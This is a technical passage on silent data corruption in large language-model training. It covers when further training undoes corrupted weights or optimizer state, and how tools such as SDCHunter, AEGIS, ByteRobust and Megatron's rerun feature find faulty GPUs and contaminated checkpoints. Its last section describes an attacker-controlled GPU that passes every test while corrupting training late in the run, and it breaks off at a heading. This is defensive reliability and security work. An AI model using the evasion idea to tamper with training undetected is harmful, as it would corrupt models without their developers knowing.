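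## When further training removes the corruption and when it does not

Training has erased a corruption when the run reaches the state it would have been in without the fault. That state is defined by a hypothetical second run with the same starting weights, data, data order and random numbers, but no fault. Let W be everything the real run stores after a given step, including every copy of every weight and all the optimizer state, and let W₀ be the corresponding state of the fault-free run. The corruption is erased if ‖W − W₀‖ falls to zero, apart from rounding, and stays there.

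A recovered loss is a weaker result, because many different sets of weights can give the same loss.

### One fault with three possible endings

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its output is a + b, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights have settled at 0.5 each when a fault raises a to 1.5.

| | a | b | Output | Distance from the fault-free weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
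| Just after the fault | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| An operator copies back the good value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradients restore both weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the loss recovers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

Copying back a good value erases the error at once, provided the operator also restores the optimizer state and the copy predates the fault.

If nobody intervenes, this model ends in the state shown in the last row. Both weights have the same gradient, so both fall by the same amount until their sum is 1. The loss returns to zero, but a is still 0.5 too high and b is now 0.5 too low.

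With different training data, the gradients would restore both weights. Suppose some examples use a alone, with a target of 0.5, and the loss adds their squared error to the original squared error. Only a = b = 0.5 now fits all the examples. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights are within 0.01 of 0.5 after about 100 steps.

The difference between the last two rows matters when the model receives a new kind of input. If training included no examples with *a* alone, the model that ended at 1 and 0 outputs 1 for such an example instead of 0.5, even though its training loss was perfect.

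### Flat directions and weight decay

Under full sharding, as shown earlier, gradients halve an error in the master copy every 69 steps if ηh is 0.01. If the curvature h is 10,000 times smaller, halving the error takes about 690,000 steps, which is longer than many training runs. If h is zero, gradients don't correct the error at all.

In the two-weight model, raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the output, so the loss is flat in that direction. The fault's error of (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Training removed the first part because it changes the output, and left the second because it doesn't.

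Language models have flat directions too. In a standard attention block, the model scores a pair of words by multiplying a query vector for one word by a key vector for the other. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every score unchanged, so no gradient pushes the weights from one version towards the other.

Weight decay acts even in flat directions. In AdamW, a common version of Adam, each step subtracts ηλw from every weight w, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. This shrinks the corrupted weight and its fault-free counterpart by the same fraction, so the difference between them shrinks by that fraction too. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the fraction is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per step, so the difference halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to 1% in about 154,000.

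Weight decay also shrinks an offset between replicas, because each replica applies the decay to its own weights. Averaged gradients alone would leave the offset in place. This only works if the optimizer applies the decay. If developers instead add a penalty for large weights to the loss, the penalty becomes part of the gradient, the all-reduce averages it, and the offset persists.

Most runs also lower the learning rate during training, which slows every kind of correction. In a run of 100,000 steps whose learning rate falls from 0.0003 to zero along a cosine curve, weight decay leaves 22% of an offset that arose at the first step.

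Further training is even less likely to correct a late fault. The learning rates over the last 10,000 steps of that run add up to the same total as about 82 steps at the peak rate. If ηh is 0.01 at the peak, 44% of an error that arises 10,000 steps before the end survives in the finished model. If the learning rate instead stops falling at 10% of its peak, almost none of the error survives.

### Optimizer state that stops a weight from moving

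A weight can also stay wrong because its optimizer state is corrupted. Suppose a fault multiplies Adam's running average *v* by 10³⁰, which almost freezes the weight. The excess shrinks by the factor β₂ at each step and takes this many steps to disappear:

ln(10³⁰) / ln(1/β₂)

Recovery takes about 1,350 steps for β₂ = 0.95 and about 69,000 for β₂ = 0.999. Most of it comes at the very end, so with β₂ = 0.95, √v is still about 7,000 times too large after 1,000 steps.

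AdamW doesn't divide weight decay by √v, so decay continues to shrink a weight that the gradients can no longer move. At a decay rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per step, the weight loses 4% of its value in 1,350 steps and 87% in 69,000. A weight that was correct when the fault occurred can therefore end up badly wrong.

If *v* becomes infinite, it never recovers, because 0.95 times infinity is still infinity. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports this in a 60-million-parameter model trained without gradient clipping, where one corrupted gradient made *v* infinite and training stalled. With clipping, the same faults caused repeated jumps in the loss, but training continued.

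Clipping can also fail if the gradient's norm overflows to infinity. The software then divides the threshold by infinity and multiplies every gradient by zero, so the optimizer moves the weights using only its running average *m* of earlier gradients. In a data-parallel run, this would waste every replica's work in that step.

Earlier simulations had linked lasting damage to optimizer state. Researchers injected about 2.9 million faults into eight-device training runs of small networks, mostly for image recognition. Between 82% and 90% of the faults had no significant effect on final accuracy. In one of the harmful patterns, accuracy fell over 10 to 100 steps and then stayed low. This happened only when the fault left enormous values in the optimizer's running averages, from about 4 billion to 10¹⁹. Doubling the length of training restored accuracy in only one of the affected networks, a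 translation model.

### How many steps one fault can cost

Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, derive an upper limit on the extra training that a corrupted set of weights requires. They assume that each step multiplies the distance to the best weights by a factor c below 1, on average, wherever the fault has put the weights. For a single fault of size δ, their limit on the number of extra steps becomes

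ln(1 + δ/d) / ln(1/c)

Here d is how far a fault-free run would be from the best weights when the fault occurs. Suppose c is 0.99, training starts 10 away from the best weights, and the fault has size 1. A fault at the first step adds at most 10 steps of training. After 500 steps, d has fallen to about 0.066, and the same fault adds up to 277 steps because it undoes much more progress.

The limit on steps grows only with the logarithm of the error, so even a weight of 10³⁸ would take no more than about 9,000 steps to return at that point. This is unrealistic for a language model, because such a weight would make the activations overflow, and Adam's cap on the size of each step would make the return far slower.

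The assumption of a fixed c also fails in flat directions, where c is 1. Qiao and colleagues point out that it fails too when a large error pushes the weights into a region from which training leads to a different solution.

Experiments on small models tested the limit on extra training steps by changing weights directly. In a classifier of handwritten digits, random changes required far fewer extra steps than the limit allows, but changes directed away from the solution required nearly that many. The number of extra steps therefore depends on an error's direction as well as its size.

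Qiao and colleagues also tested a partial reload, in which the operator restores only the lost weights from a checkpoint and keeps the rest. If a random 1/64 of the weights is lost, the root-mean-square change to the model is an eighth of what a full reload would cause. When their models lost a quarter of their weights, the partial reload saved 59% to 89% of the extra training steps that a full reload required. But it leaves a mixture of old and new weights that the fault-free run never contained. In the mixture-of-experts run whose experts returned to older versions, a similar mixture did lasting harm.

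### Faults that keep recurring

The limit assumes that the faults stop. If a defective GPU adds ε to the same weight at every step, the weight's error e changes like this:

e ← (1 − ηh) e + ε

The error stops growing at ε/(ηh), when the gradients remove as much error as the fault adds. With ηh = 0.01, that is 100ε. Qiao and colleagues' result for faults in every step is equivalent to 99ε, because they add the fault just before the training step, which immediately removes 1% of it.

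Rarer faults leave time for correction. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* tested four fault rates on the 60-million-parameter model, which makes it possible to compare the one-weight formula with a real network:

| Faults occur | Largest error in the one-weight model | Language model's loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 4.30 |
| Every 1,000 steps | ε | 4.30 |
| Every 100 steps | 1.6ε | 4.33 |
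| Every 10 steps | 10.5ε | 4.77 |
| Every step | 100ε | 7.38 |

The two columns measure different things, but both rise steeply once faults arrive faster than training can correct them. At the lowest fault rate, the language model had only about one fault during the test.

These figures for the one-weight model assume that every fault pushes in the same direction. If the signs are random, faults at every step produce a typical error of only about 7ε. In a flat direction, no gradient counteracts the faults, so they accumulate. After 10,000 steps, the error is 10,000ε if they all push the same way and typically about 100ε if the signs are random.

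### Equal loss with different weights

In experiments on defective hardware, the loss usually recovers but the weights end up different from those of a healthy run. This happened on the 15 defective machines that Ma and colleagues tested. Each machine trained a model with the same design and size as Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps, using tensor parallelism only within the machine, so no healthy replica diluted the errors.

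How fast the weights drifted depended little on how often a machine produced errors. In a separate test, errors affected 2.9% of the attention block's outputs on the worst machine and none on several others. Yet the weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines. On one machine, the weights matched the healthy ones exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only trigger the drift, and that the shape of the loss mainly determines its speed. The one-weight model suggests how this could work. Each step multiplies a difference by 1 − ηh, so the difference grows if h is negative or ηh exceeds 2. At 1% growth per step, a difference of one part in ten million becomes a million times larger in about 1,400 steps, so the size of the original error hardly matters.

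Permanent faults produce the same pattern in simulation. *LLM-PRISM* reports that the weights of a small GPT-2 model moved further and further from the fault-free weights at every fault rate, even where the loss looked the same as in fault-free training.

Different weights don't necessarily make a worse model, since changing the order of the training examples also leads to different weights. Ma and colleagues compared the effects of reshuffling the examples and training on faulty machines when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an already trained language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On a set of maths problems, reshuffling changed 57% of the answers, while training on a faulty machine changed at most 42%. On science questions, however, the worst faulty machine changed more answers (21%) than reshuffling did (15%).

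### When the loss does not recover

Of the 90 models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on faulty machines, 88 scored within about four percentage points of the model from a healthy machine. The other two, both from machine 6, got every test question wrong. The healthy versions scored 91% and 87% on the same two reading-comprehension tests.

Timing made a difference in the first of these tests. On machines 4 and 7, the loss jumped in the middle of fine-tuning but settled again, and both models scored 90%. On machine 6, it jumped near the end, so it's unclear whether more training would have helped the model recover.

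The size of the gradient errors did not predict this failure. In the pretraining test, machine 6's largest gradient error was only 0.4%. Machine 11 had the largest error of any machine, 5.1%, but its fine-tuned models were normal.

Later tests on 12 faulty machines linked the harm to how stable the training was. Engineers trained a 24-layer language model for 5,000 steps with different learning rates and values of β₂:

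| Learning rate | β₂ | Loss on a healthy machine | Worst result on a faulty machine | Machines more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | 0.27% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | 3.08% higher | 6 |

The harm at β₂ = 0.999 fits the calculation above, in which a higher β₂ preserves a corrupted *v* for longer. But a higher β₂ also made training less stable on healthy machines, so the table isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

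Faults did more damage early in training. When the engineers started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, after the learning rate had finished rising, the rate of 0.005 no longer caused divergence, and the worst loss was only 0.05% higher. Late faults do more damage under Qiao and colleagues' formula because it uses the same c throughout training, while in a real network the loss curves more sharply at the start. But with other settings and a healthy checkpoint from step 3,000, five machines still ended more than 0.5% worse.

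In a model with wider layers, one machine produced NaNs. The engineers repeated the run and skipped every step that contained a NaN, but training still diverged after about 1,500 steps. The machine's finite errors were enough to make the gradients explode.

### Which errors fade and which persist

Where an error occurs affects how long it lasts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the outputs of different parts of two small language models. Each fault affected 100,000 numbers, and faults occurred in 1% of training steps. They recorded both the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the last step.

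Faults in the feed-forward block caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Attention converts the scores from queries and keys into shares that add up to 1, so a wrong score can't produce an enormous output. It can still make the model draw on the wrong words, and the model then learns from the result. The difference is "persistent" only in a narrow sense, because one of the two runs lasted just 814 steps, about eight of them faulty.

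A fault's location made much less difference in the backward pass. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* found that faults there did far more harm than faults in the forward pass, because they go directly into the gradients.

It also measured how much training the model loses. A fault at step 500 that lasted for one step had no visible effect on the loss at step 1,000, while one that lasted for nine steps raised the loss from 4.30 to 4.35. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, faults occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted for one to five steps each:

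| Parameters | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. In the runs shown in the last column, the software repeated any step with a suspicious update, which brought the loss back to normal. The faults were switched off during the repeats, so the results could be worse with a GPU that repeats the same fault.

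A normal loss after such repairs doesn't prove that the corruption is gone. Xia and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on six GPUs using data parallelism, and injected 813 faults over 814 steps, each affecting 10 numbers. Without protection, the final loss was 0.017 higher than without faults, and the weights differed from the fault-free ones by 0.69%. With their protection method, the loss was within 0.00004 of the fault-free value, but the weights still differed by 0.03%, and the most likely next word differed between the two models in 0.9% of cases. Some of that may be ordinary variation, since their fault-free runs also differed slightly from one another.

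### What is unknown about large sharded runs

None of these language-model experiments deliberately corrupted a stored weight. Xia and colleagues did not alter the weights or optimizer state, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* changed only the inputs to individual multiplications. The defective machines may have corrupted stored weights, but the experiments did not isolate such cases. The prediction that gradients pull a wrong master copy back therefore rests on the mathematics and on Qiao and colleagues' experiments with much smaller models.

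Large sharded runs also separate a GPU's gradient errors from its errors in updating the weights it owns, which occurred together on Ma and colleagues' machines. Averaging dilutes the gradient errors but not the update errors. Nobody has measured which kind does more harm in a language model.

The experiments were also too short to test the slow forms of correction. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model's settings, weight decay would remove at most 2% of an offset in 10,000 steps. A corrupted *v* that takes 69,000 steps to recover would outlast every run.

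Fault rates in production are much lower than in these experiments. If each corrupted step set training back by 35 steps, Google's rate of one corrupted step in 6,700 would slow training by about 0.5%. Averaging over thousands of GPUs dilutes most gradient errors, so the actual slowdown could be smaller. But it could also be larger, because the tests with wider layers suggest that larger models are more likely to fail outright.

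## How faulty GPUs are found under each layout

Every method for finding a faulty GPU needs a second result to compare with the GPU's own, because a single number isn't enough to tell whether it is right. The second result can come from a copy of the weights that the layout already keeps, from repeating the calculation, or from an algebraic rule that correct results obey.

After a fault is over, the only way to find a wrong weight is to compare against a stored copy. Suppose a weight has changed from 0.5 to 1 and the input is 2. The GPU calculates 2 instead of 1. Repeating the multiplication gives 2 again, and the result passes any arithmetic check because the GPU multiplied correctly. A replica that still stores 0.5 gets 1, so comparing the two results exposes the error. Repetition and arithmetic checks can catch a GPU only while it is miscalculating. Full sharding keeps no second copy,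 so a fully sharded run has to catch the fault as it happens or go back to an old checkpoint.

### Comparing copies that the layout keeps

| Layout | What exists more than once | What a comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated data parallelism | All weights and optimizer state | Any error that stays on one replica |
| ZeRO stages 1 and 2 | Working copies | A working copy that changed after the all-gather |
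| Full sharding | Buffers only | Almost nothing |
| Hybrid sharding | Each group's master copies, unless the groups divide them | An error that stays in one group |
| Tensor parallelism | Layer-norm and other undivided weights | Errors in less than 1% of the model |
| Pipeline parallelism | Shared embeddings, in some models | A difference between the first and last stages |
| Expert parallelism | Everything except the experts, unless the run shards it | An error in one GPU's router or attention weights |

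Most large runs combine layouts, so a slice of a layer or an expert may also have a duplicate in another data-parallel replica.

NVIDIA's Megatron software includes a comparison much like the one Adept built. NVIDIA documents a function that hashes all the model's parameters, shares the hashes among the data-parallel replicas with an all-gather, and compares them. AMD's *Megatron backend configuration reference*, which lists the settings for running Megatron through AMD's training software, includes an option to run this comparison at regular intervals. It describes the option as a debugging aid that is off by default. The checks for loss spikes and unusually large gradients are also off by default, and only the check for NaN is on.

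The comparison is much weaker when the run shards its optimizer state, as AMD's standard pretraining settings do, because the ranks then compare working copies that they all received from the same owner. It misses the owner's errors, which persist, and detects only errors that the next all-gather would overwrite.

### Replaying the same batches on two halves of the cluster

In normal training, replicas process different examples, so their weights should match but their activations shouldn't. SDCHunter, a tool that Zheng and colleagues built for ByteDance, gives two sets of GPUs the same examples, which makes the activations comparable too. It starts when a run shows something suspicious, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash:

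1. SDCHunter divides the data-parallel groups into two halves. Both halves load the latest checkpoint and receive the same batches.
2. They repeat fewer than 100 training steps. At each pipeline boundary, SDCHunter hashes the data that one stage sends to the next.
3. It compares the hashes from the two halves. If the output of stage 1 matches in the forward pass and the output of stage 2 doesn't, the fault is in stage 2 of one half.
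4. If the two halves disagree and there is no majority, SDCHunter runs the same batches on a third set of healthy spare machines.
5. It removes the data-parallel group that differs, and training resumes on the remaining machines within an hour.
6. The removed group and a healthy one then repeat the suspicious step. SDCHunter compares their intermediate results layer by layer, and the first mismatch identifies the faulty GPU, usually within another hour.

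The second comparison is necessary because all the GPUs in a tensor-parallel group hold the same wrong sum by the time the data reaches the pipeline boundary. Only the results from before the sum show which GPU produced the error.

Comparing everything from the start would be too slow. When ByteDance's engineers hashed the result of every operation, running time rose by 684%. Heavy monitoring also lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, possibly because it altered the timing of operations. Hashing only at pipeline boundaries added 3.8% to 3.9% to the running time on 128 GPUs and 1.1% to 2.3% on 512.

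The first comparison is incomplete under expert parallelism. Modern training software often merges the experts' calculations with the communication between their GPUs, so SDCHunter can't read the data those GPUs exchange.

In principle, the replay would also work for a fully sharded run, because it creates a second copy of the training state, which normal training lacks. Each half of the GPUs would have to hold the whole state, so each GPU would store twice as much. The replay can find a GPU that miscalculates again, but it can't detect a wrong weight already in the checkpoint, because both halves load that weight and their hashes match.

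### What the loss misses

Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training runs and compared several ways of detecting them:

| Method | Faults detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss | 16% | 127 steps |
| Watching the gradient norm | 17% | 109 steps |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 33% | 25 steps |
| SDCHunter | 91% | 3 steps |

Their perturbation test helps explain the first row. Altering a tenth of the values in a run changed the loss only slightly, whereas changing a single bit is enough to change a hash.

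SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs in production by the time Zheng and colleagues published their results in July 2026. Monitoring the loss and gradient norm would have detected a quarter of the confirmed cases, and hardware diagnostics 30%. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter's coverage of real cases was 100%, but this excludes any defective GPUs that nobody has confirmed. Its 91% coverage of injected faults is more informative, although real defects may behave differently.

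SDCHunter needs deterministic training, because a harmless rounding difference changes a hash just as a fault does. ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the order in which GPUs add numbers and the way they communicate. It does this in production as well as in replays, so a replay repeats the original run exactly. This changes training speed by less than 0.01%, and debugging takes 70% less time. ByteDance had to rewrite some of its operations to achieve this, and AMD's reference describes Megatron's deterministic mode as slower.

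Without determinism, ordinary variation can hide a fault. In one ByteDance test, going from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. Changing only the network connections between the GPUs also changed the loss.

The method also assumes that at least one replica is healthy during the replay. If every replica made the same error at the same time, the hashes would match. Hardware defects are rare and independent, so they are unlikely to cause this, but software bugs normally do because they affect every replica alike. An attacker who controls a GPU could also falsify its hashes.

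### A wrong embedding shard in a tensor-parallel group

Engineers can find software bugs by comparing a run with one that uses different software. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this at ByteDance. The tool hashes the inputs and outputs of operations that every version of a model has in common, such as attention and layer normalization, and finds the first operation where two runs differ.

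In one case, ByteDance was training a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs with tensor parallelism. After more than 3,000 steps, a software bug caused a timing error in the backward pass, which corrupted a few rows of one GPU's part of the embedding. In the next forward pass, the error spread through that GPU's tensor-parallel group and on to later layers.

The loss in that step differed from the correct value by only 0.00001. By the time the difference was easy to see, most GPUs held wrong numbers. An alert about the gradient norm prompted an investigation, but experts spent five days rerunning experiments and swapping components without finding the cause. OpGuard reduces diagnosis time from days to minutes.

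Zhou and colleagues also report that a separate OpGuard mode that runs during training has detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption. ByteDance uses OpGuard and SDCHunter together, so some of these cases may involve GPUs already counted among SDCHunter's 40.

### ByteRobust's two groupings

ByteRobust (Wan, Liu and colleagues, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025) narrows the search for faulty GPUs by sorting the machines into groups twice. It reduces the number of data-parallel replicas but keeps the tensor- and pipeline-parallel layout unchanged.

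For example, with 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, ByteRobust first puts consecutive machines into groups of four, and each group replays the job. In the second round, it groups machines whose numbers have the same remainder when divided by 6. If the fault appears in the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 in the first round and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 in the second, the faulty machine is number 13, the only one in both groups.

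The search finds an intermittent fault only if the fault appears in both rounds. If it has a 50% chance of appearing in each, the search succeeds only a quarter of the time. ByteRobust also replays a model with fewer layers. Zheng and colleagues replay the full model because many defects appear only with particular operations and values, which a smaller model may not reproduce. ByteRobust's search also assumes a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. The search is a last resort, and only 1.23% of the failures in 19 large training jobs required it.

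When a job hangs or slows down, ByteRobust looks for processes stuck at a different point in the program from the others, finds the parallel group they share and removes the whole group rather than trying to identify the exact machine. In one incident, it removed a pipeline of six machines, and several days of testing later showed that two of them had defective cores. The four healthy machines were idle during the tests, but the rest of the cluster didn't have to wait for the results.

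Removing a whole group could also remove the backups of its data, so ByteRobust keeps backups of the sharded optimizer state in the memory of machines outside the owner's data-, tensor- and pipeline-parallel groups. These backups protect against losing a machine, but not against a wrong value, because they are copies of whatever the owner stored.

### Repeating a suspicious step

A run without duplicate weights can still check for a faulty GPU by repeating a step. NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine* describes an experimental Megatron feature that does this when a result looks suspicious, such as a loss that is NaN or ten times larger than any recent value. Megatron first repeats the forward and backward pass on the same GPU. If the result changes, the error was temporary. If it doesn't, Megatron saves a checkpoint and repeats the step on a different GPU. If the second GPU produces a different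 result, the first has a persistent fault. If the result is identical, the calculation was correct for its inputs.

A wrong stored weight would pass this test, because every GPU that computes with it gets the same result. NVIDIA notes that the feature can't catch errors from earlier steps. It also doesn't repeat the optimizer's update, which happens only after the forward and backward pass has been accepted. If an owner miscalculates an update under full sharding, the wrong weight becomes an input to the next step, and repeating that step can't reveal it. The feature also repeats a step only when something looks wrong, and NVIDIA's example configuration checks the loss for NaN but not for spikes.

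*Gemini 2.5* describes a similar method that Google uses on its TPUs. The system immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares each chip's checksums of intermediate results across the two attempts, so it doesn't need a second replica. It usually identifies a faulty chip within a few minutes. In earlier runs, this could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted. Most repeats are false alarms, but repeats are rare enough to add little overhead.

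Running the same computation twice on one chip and comparing the results won't reveal an error that repeats exactly, but many defects are less consistent than that. Lei and colleagues found that all the faulty GPUs they observed made errors only intermittently. One of them ran the same small training job 50 times and produced a different loss only once. However, some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied made an error in every replay.

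### Repeating calculations before anything looks wrong

Some systems continually repeat a sample of their calculations, so they can detect faults that cause no visible symptom. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), about a language model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes GPUs that calculate some attention gradients twice and compare the results bit by bit. The developers chose this calculation because they found it the most sensitive to silent corruption, as it uses matrix and vector arithmetic at the same time. They can set how often the check runs. More frequent checks cover more calculations but take more computing time.

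Xia and colleagues recompute only the queries and keys in attention, where the faults with the longest-lasting effects occurred in their tests. They also check for abnormal growth in the residual connection. If either check fails, the system repeats the whole step before updating the weights. On the larger of their two models, the checks detected 43% of forward-pass faults that affected 10 numbers and 86% of those that affected 100,000. They caught every fault in the queries and keys. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without faults.

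Google's Ironwood TPU, from 2025, has hardware that checks some of the chip's arithmetic by repeating it. The chip's vector unit has many lanes that do the same kind of arithmetic in parallel. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the chip randomly selects some operations and repeats them when part of the vector unit would otherwise be idle. It repeats the work of odd-numbered lanes on even-numbered ones, so a lane that always makes the same mistake gives a different answer from the lane that checks it. The check doesn't slow the chip down, and it has found defective chips that passed every other test.

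This kind of check may be especially useful for sharded training. The vector unit handles arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, which probably includes the optimizer's updates, so the check could catch an owner's miscalculated update as it happens, if that update is in the sample. Ironwood's matrix unit instead has a built-in self-test with fixed test patterns, which could miss a defect that appears only with particular training data.

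### AEGIS: second answers at little extra cost

AEGIS, the detector that Lei and colleagues developed at ByteDance, runs throughout training. It checks results against calculations that the training software already repeats and against algebraic rules, both of which add little overhead.

When a run calculates its activations twice to save memory, AEGIS makes a short fingerprint of each version and compares the two. It needs to check only the last result in each repeated sequence, because an earlier error would normally change that result too. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected in production. It covers less of the model when developers have enough memory to keep their activations instead of recalculating them.

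Under full sharding, the same comparison could also detect some wrong master copies. The ranks gather the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. If an owner's weight changes from 0.5 to 1 in between, every rank recalculates its activations with the new value, and the fingerprints no longer match. The comparison wouldn't detect a change that disappears when the owner rounds the weight to 16 bits, or one that occurs before the first all-gather. It also can't detect wrong master copies this way under ZeRO stages 1 and 2, because each rank uses the same working copy in both passes.

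For matrix multiplication, AEGIS uses an algebraic rule. Suppose a GPU multiplies these matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4]
B = [5 6; 7 8]
AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. AEGIS can get the same sums without AB by multiplying A by the row sums of B, 11 and 15, which gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU calculates 52 instead of 50, the second row of AB adds up to 95 instead of 93 and the check fails. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, multiplying A by the row sums takes 1/8,192 as many multiplications as calculating AB.

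However, the check uses the same B as the original calculation. If B contains a wrong weight, both sides contain the same error and the sums agree.

In attention, each word draws on one or more words in shares that add up to 1, so the backward pass divides the word's gradient among them without changing the total. Suppose the gradients for two words are 3 and 5. The first word draws only on itself, and the second takes 40% from the first word and 60% from itself. The first word then receives 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 and the second receives 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the total is still 8. A fault that swapped the 40% and the 60% would also leave the total at 8, so comparing totals would not detect it.

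### Separating faults from rounding

Algebraic checks used to work poorly in language-model training because rounding to 16 bits makes the two sums differ even on a healthy GPU. GPUs add up the products in 32 bits and round only the final result, so AEGIS takes its sums before the rounding. In tests, it detected almost all injected faults about as large as the typical difference between its two sums. With sums taken after rounding, a fault had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be detected. In production, checks that used sums taken after rounding never located a faulty GPU.

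A mismatch doesn't prove there is a fault, so AEGIS saves the row with the largest mismatch, repeats the calculation later and reports a fault only if the bits differ. It runs these repeats while GPUs are waiting for other pipeline stages. A run without pipeline parallelism doesn't have these gaps, so the repeats would have to fit into a short period that AEGIS reserves at the end of each step.

Full sharding would also complicate the repeats. AEGIS normally doesn't save the weights for a repeat because they are still in memory, but a rank in a fully sharded run frees them after each layer, so it would have to keep some of them or gather them again.

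AEGIS also compares the size of the mismatches across data-parallel ranks. It issues a warning if one rank's mismatch is, for example, a million times the 90th percentile across ranks. This doesn't require the ranks to have the same examples or shards, so it could work where comparing weights can't. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs that later proved faulty. Six came from a single GPU that kept raising suspicion for a month but passed every offline test. Three occurred early in training, when unusual values are common.

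Checking every matrix multiplication slowed training by up to 2.6%. In production, ByteDance checks only a random sample, which reduces the slowdown to 0.86%. At that setting, AEGIS found 13 faulty GPUs. Other tests found one more, whose error occurred outside the model's main layers.

Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines that had already produced silent errors. It detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostics detected two. The comparison is biased in AEGIS's favour, because all eight machines had passed offline tests before they entered the cluster. AEGIS combines several methods, and none of them found all eight machines alone.

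AEGIS doesn't yet cover some simple operations that treat each number separately. Adam's update consists of such operations, so AEGIS could miss an owner's miscalculated update.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

Restarting from a checkpoint doesn't help for long if the faulty GPU remains in the cluster. Engineers at ByteDance started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same machines. The loss spiked in the first two but not in the next two. It then spiked again in the fifth and sixth runs, at different steps, which suggested a hardware fault. Rebooting isn't a reliable repair either. One GPU passed all offline tests after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

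After removing the faulty GPU, the operator needs a checkpoint saved before that GPU's first error. According to NVIDIA's documentation, when a run shards its optimizer state, each rank saves its own shard and reloads it after a restart. An error in a saved shard therefore returns with the checkpoint. Wrong gradients affect the checkpoint under every layout.

NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.validation* describes a function that hashes every file in a checkpoint and can later confirm that none has changed. This check can't detect a weight that was already wrong when the rank saved it, because the hash is computed from the file containing the wrong value, just as ECC memory stores valid check bits for a wrong sum.

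The number of contaminated checkpoints depends on how long the fault stays hidden. Zheng and colleagues estimated this number for different error rates, measured as the share of steps in which a GPU makes a visible error. The last two columns show how much work it takes to retrain and to find the GPU with older replay methods, as a share of a full training run.

| Steps with a visible error | Expected steps until one appears | Contaminated checkpoints | Retraining | Finding the GPU |
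|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | 10 | at most 1 | 0.02% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 100 | about 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | at least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | at least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

For the rarest faults, finding the faulty GPU would take almost three times as much computing as training the model. Retraining would take far less computing, even after ten contaminated checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues call these estimates optimistic and say the real amounts were much higher.

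Faster detection keeps more checkpoints uncorrupted. If a run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, a fault that goes unnoticed for 127 steps contaminates at least one. A three-step delay has a 3% chance of including a checkpoint. Google's and Megatron's methods can catch an error in the forward or backward pass within the same step. If they catch it before the optimizer updates the weights, the error never reaches a checkpoint.

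Deterministic training also lets the operator test a checkpoint by repeating every step since the previous checkpoint on healthy GPUs, which should reproduce the later one exactly. If they don't, the later checkpoint is contaminated and the operator can continue from the new result. The test can't detect an error already in the earlier checkpoint, because both runs start from it.

ByteRobust can save the training state after every step with less than 0.9% overhead, so a crash wastes very little work. But more frequent checkpoints don't by themselves solve the problem of silent errors. If an error goes unnoticed for 127 steps, the last 127 checkpoints contain its effects, and the operator needs an older one.

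## What one compromised GPU can achieve under each layout

Engineers can usually detect a defective GPU by repeating its work, because it miscalculates again. But an attacker who controls a GPU's software can make it calculate correctly during every test and incorrectly at a moment the attacker chooses. Computer scientists call such a GPU Byzantine, meaning that it may do anything, including send numbers it never calculated.

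Deliberate errors add up faster than accidental ones because an attacker can make them all point in the same direction. An attacker can also act late in the run, when the low learning rate gives training little chance to undo the change.

If training is deterministic, a compromised GPU that behaves correctly during a replay can reveal its earlier corruption, because the replay produces the correct weights, which don't match the original run's. Suppose the GPU wrote a wrong weight under full sharding, and the ranks that received its weights kept a hash of them at every step. The first hash to differ in the replay would be the one for the compromised GPU's shard.

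### One GPU among 16,384

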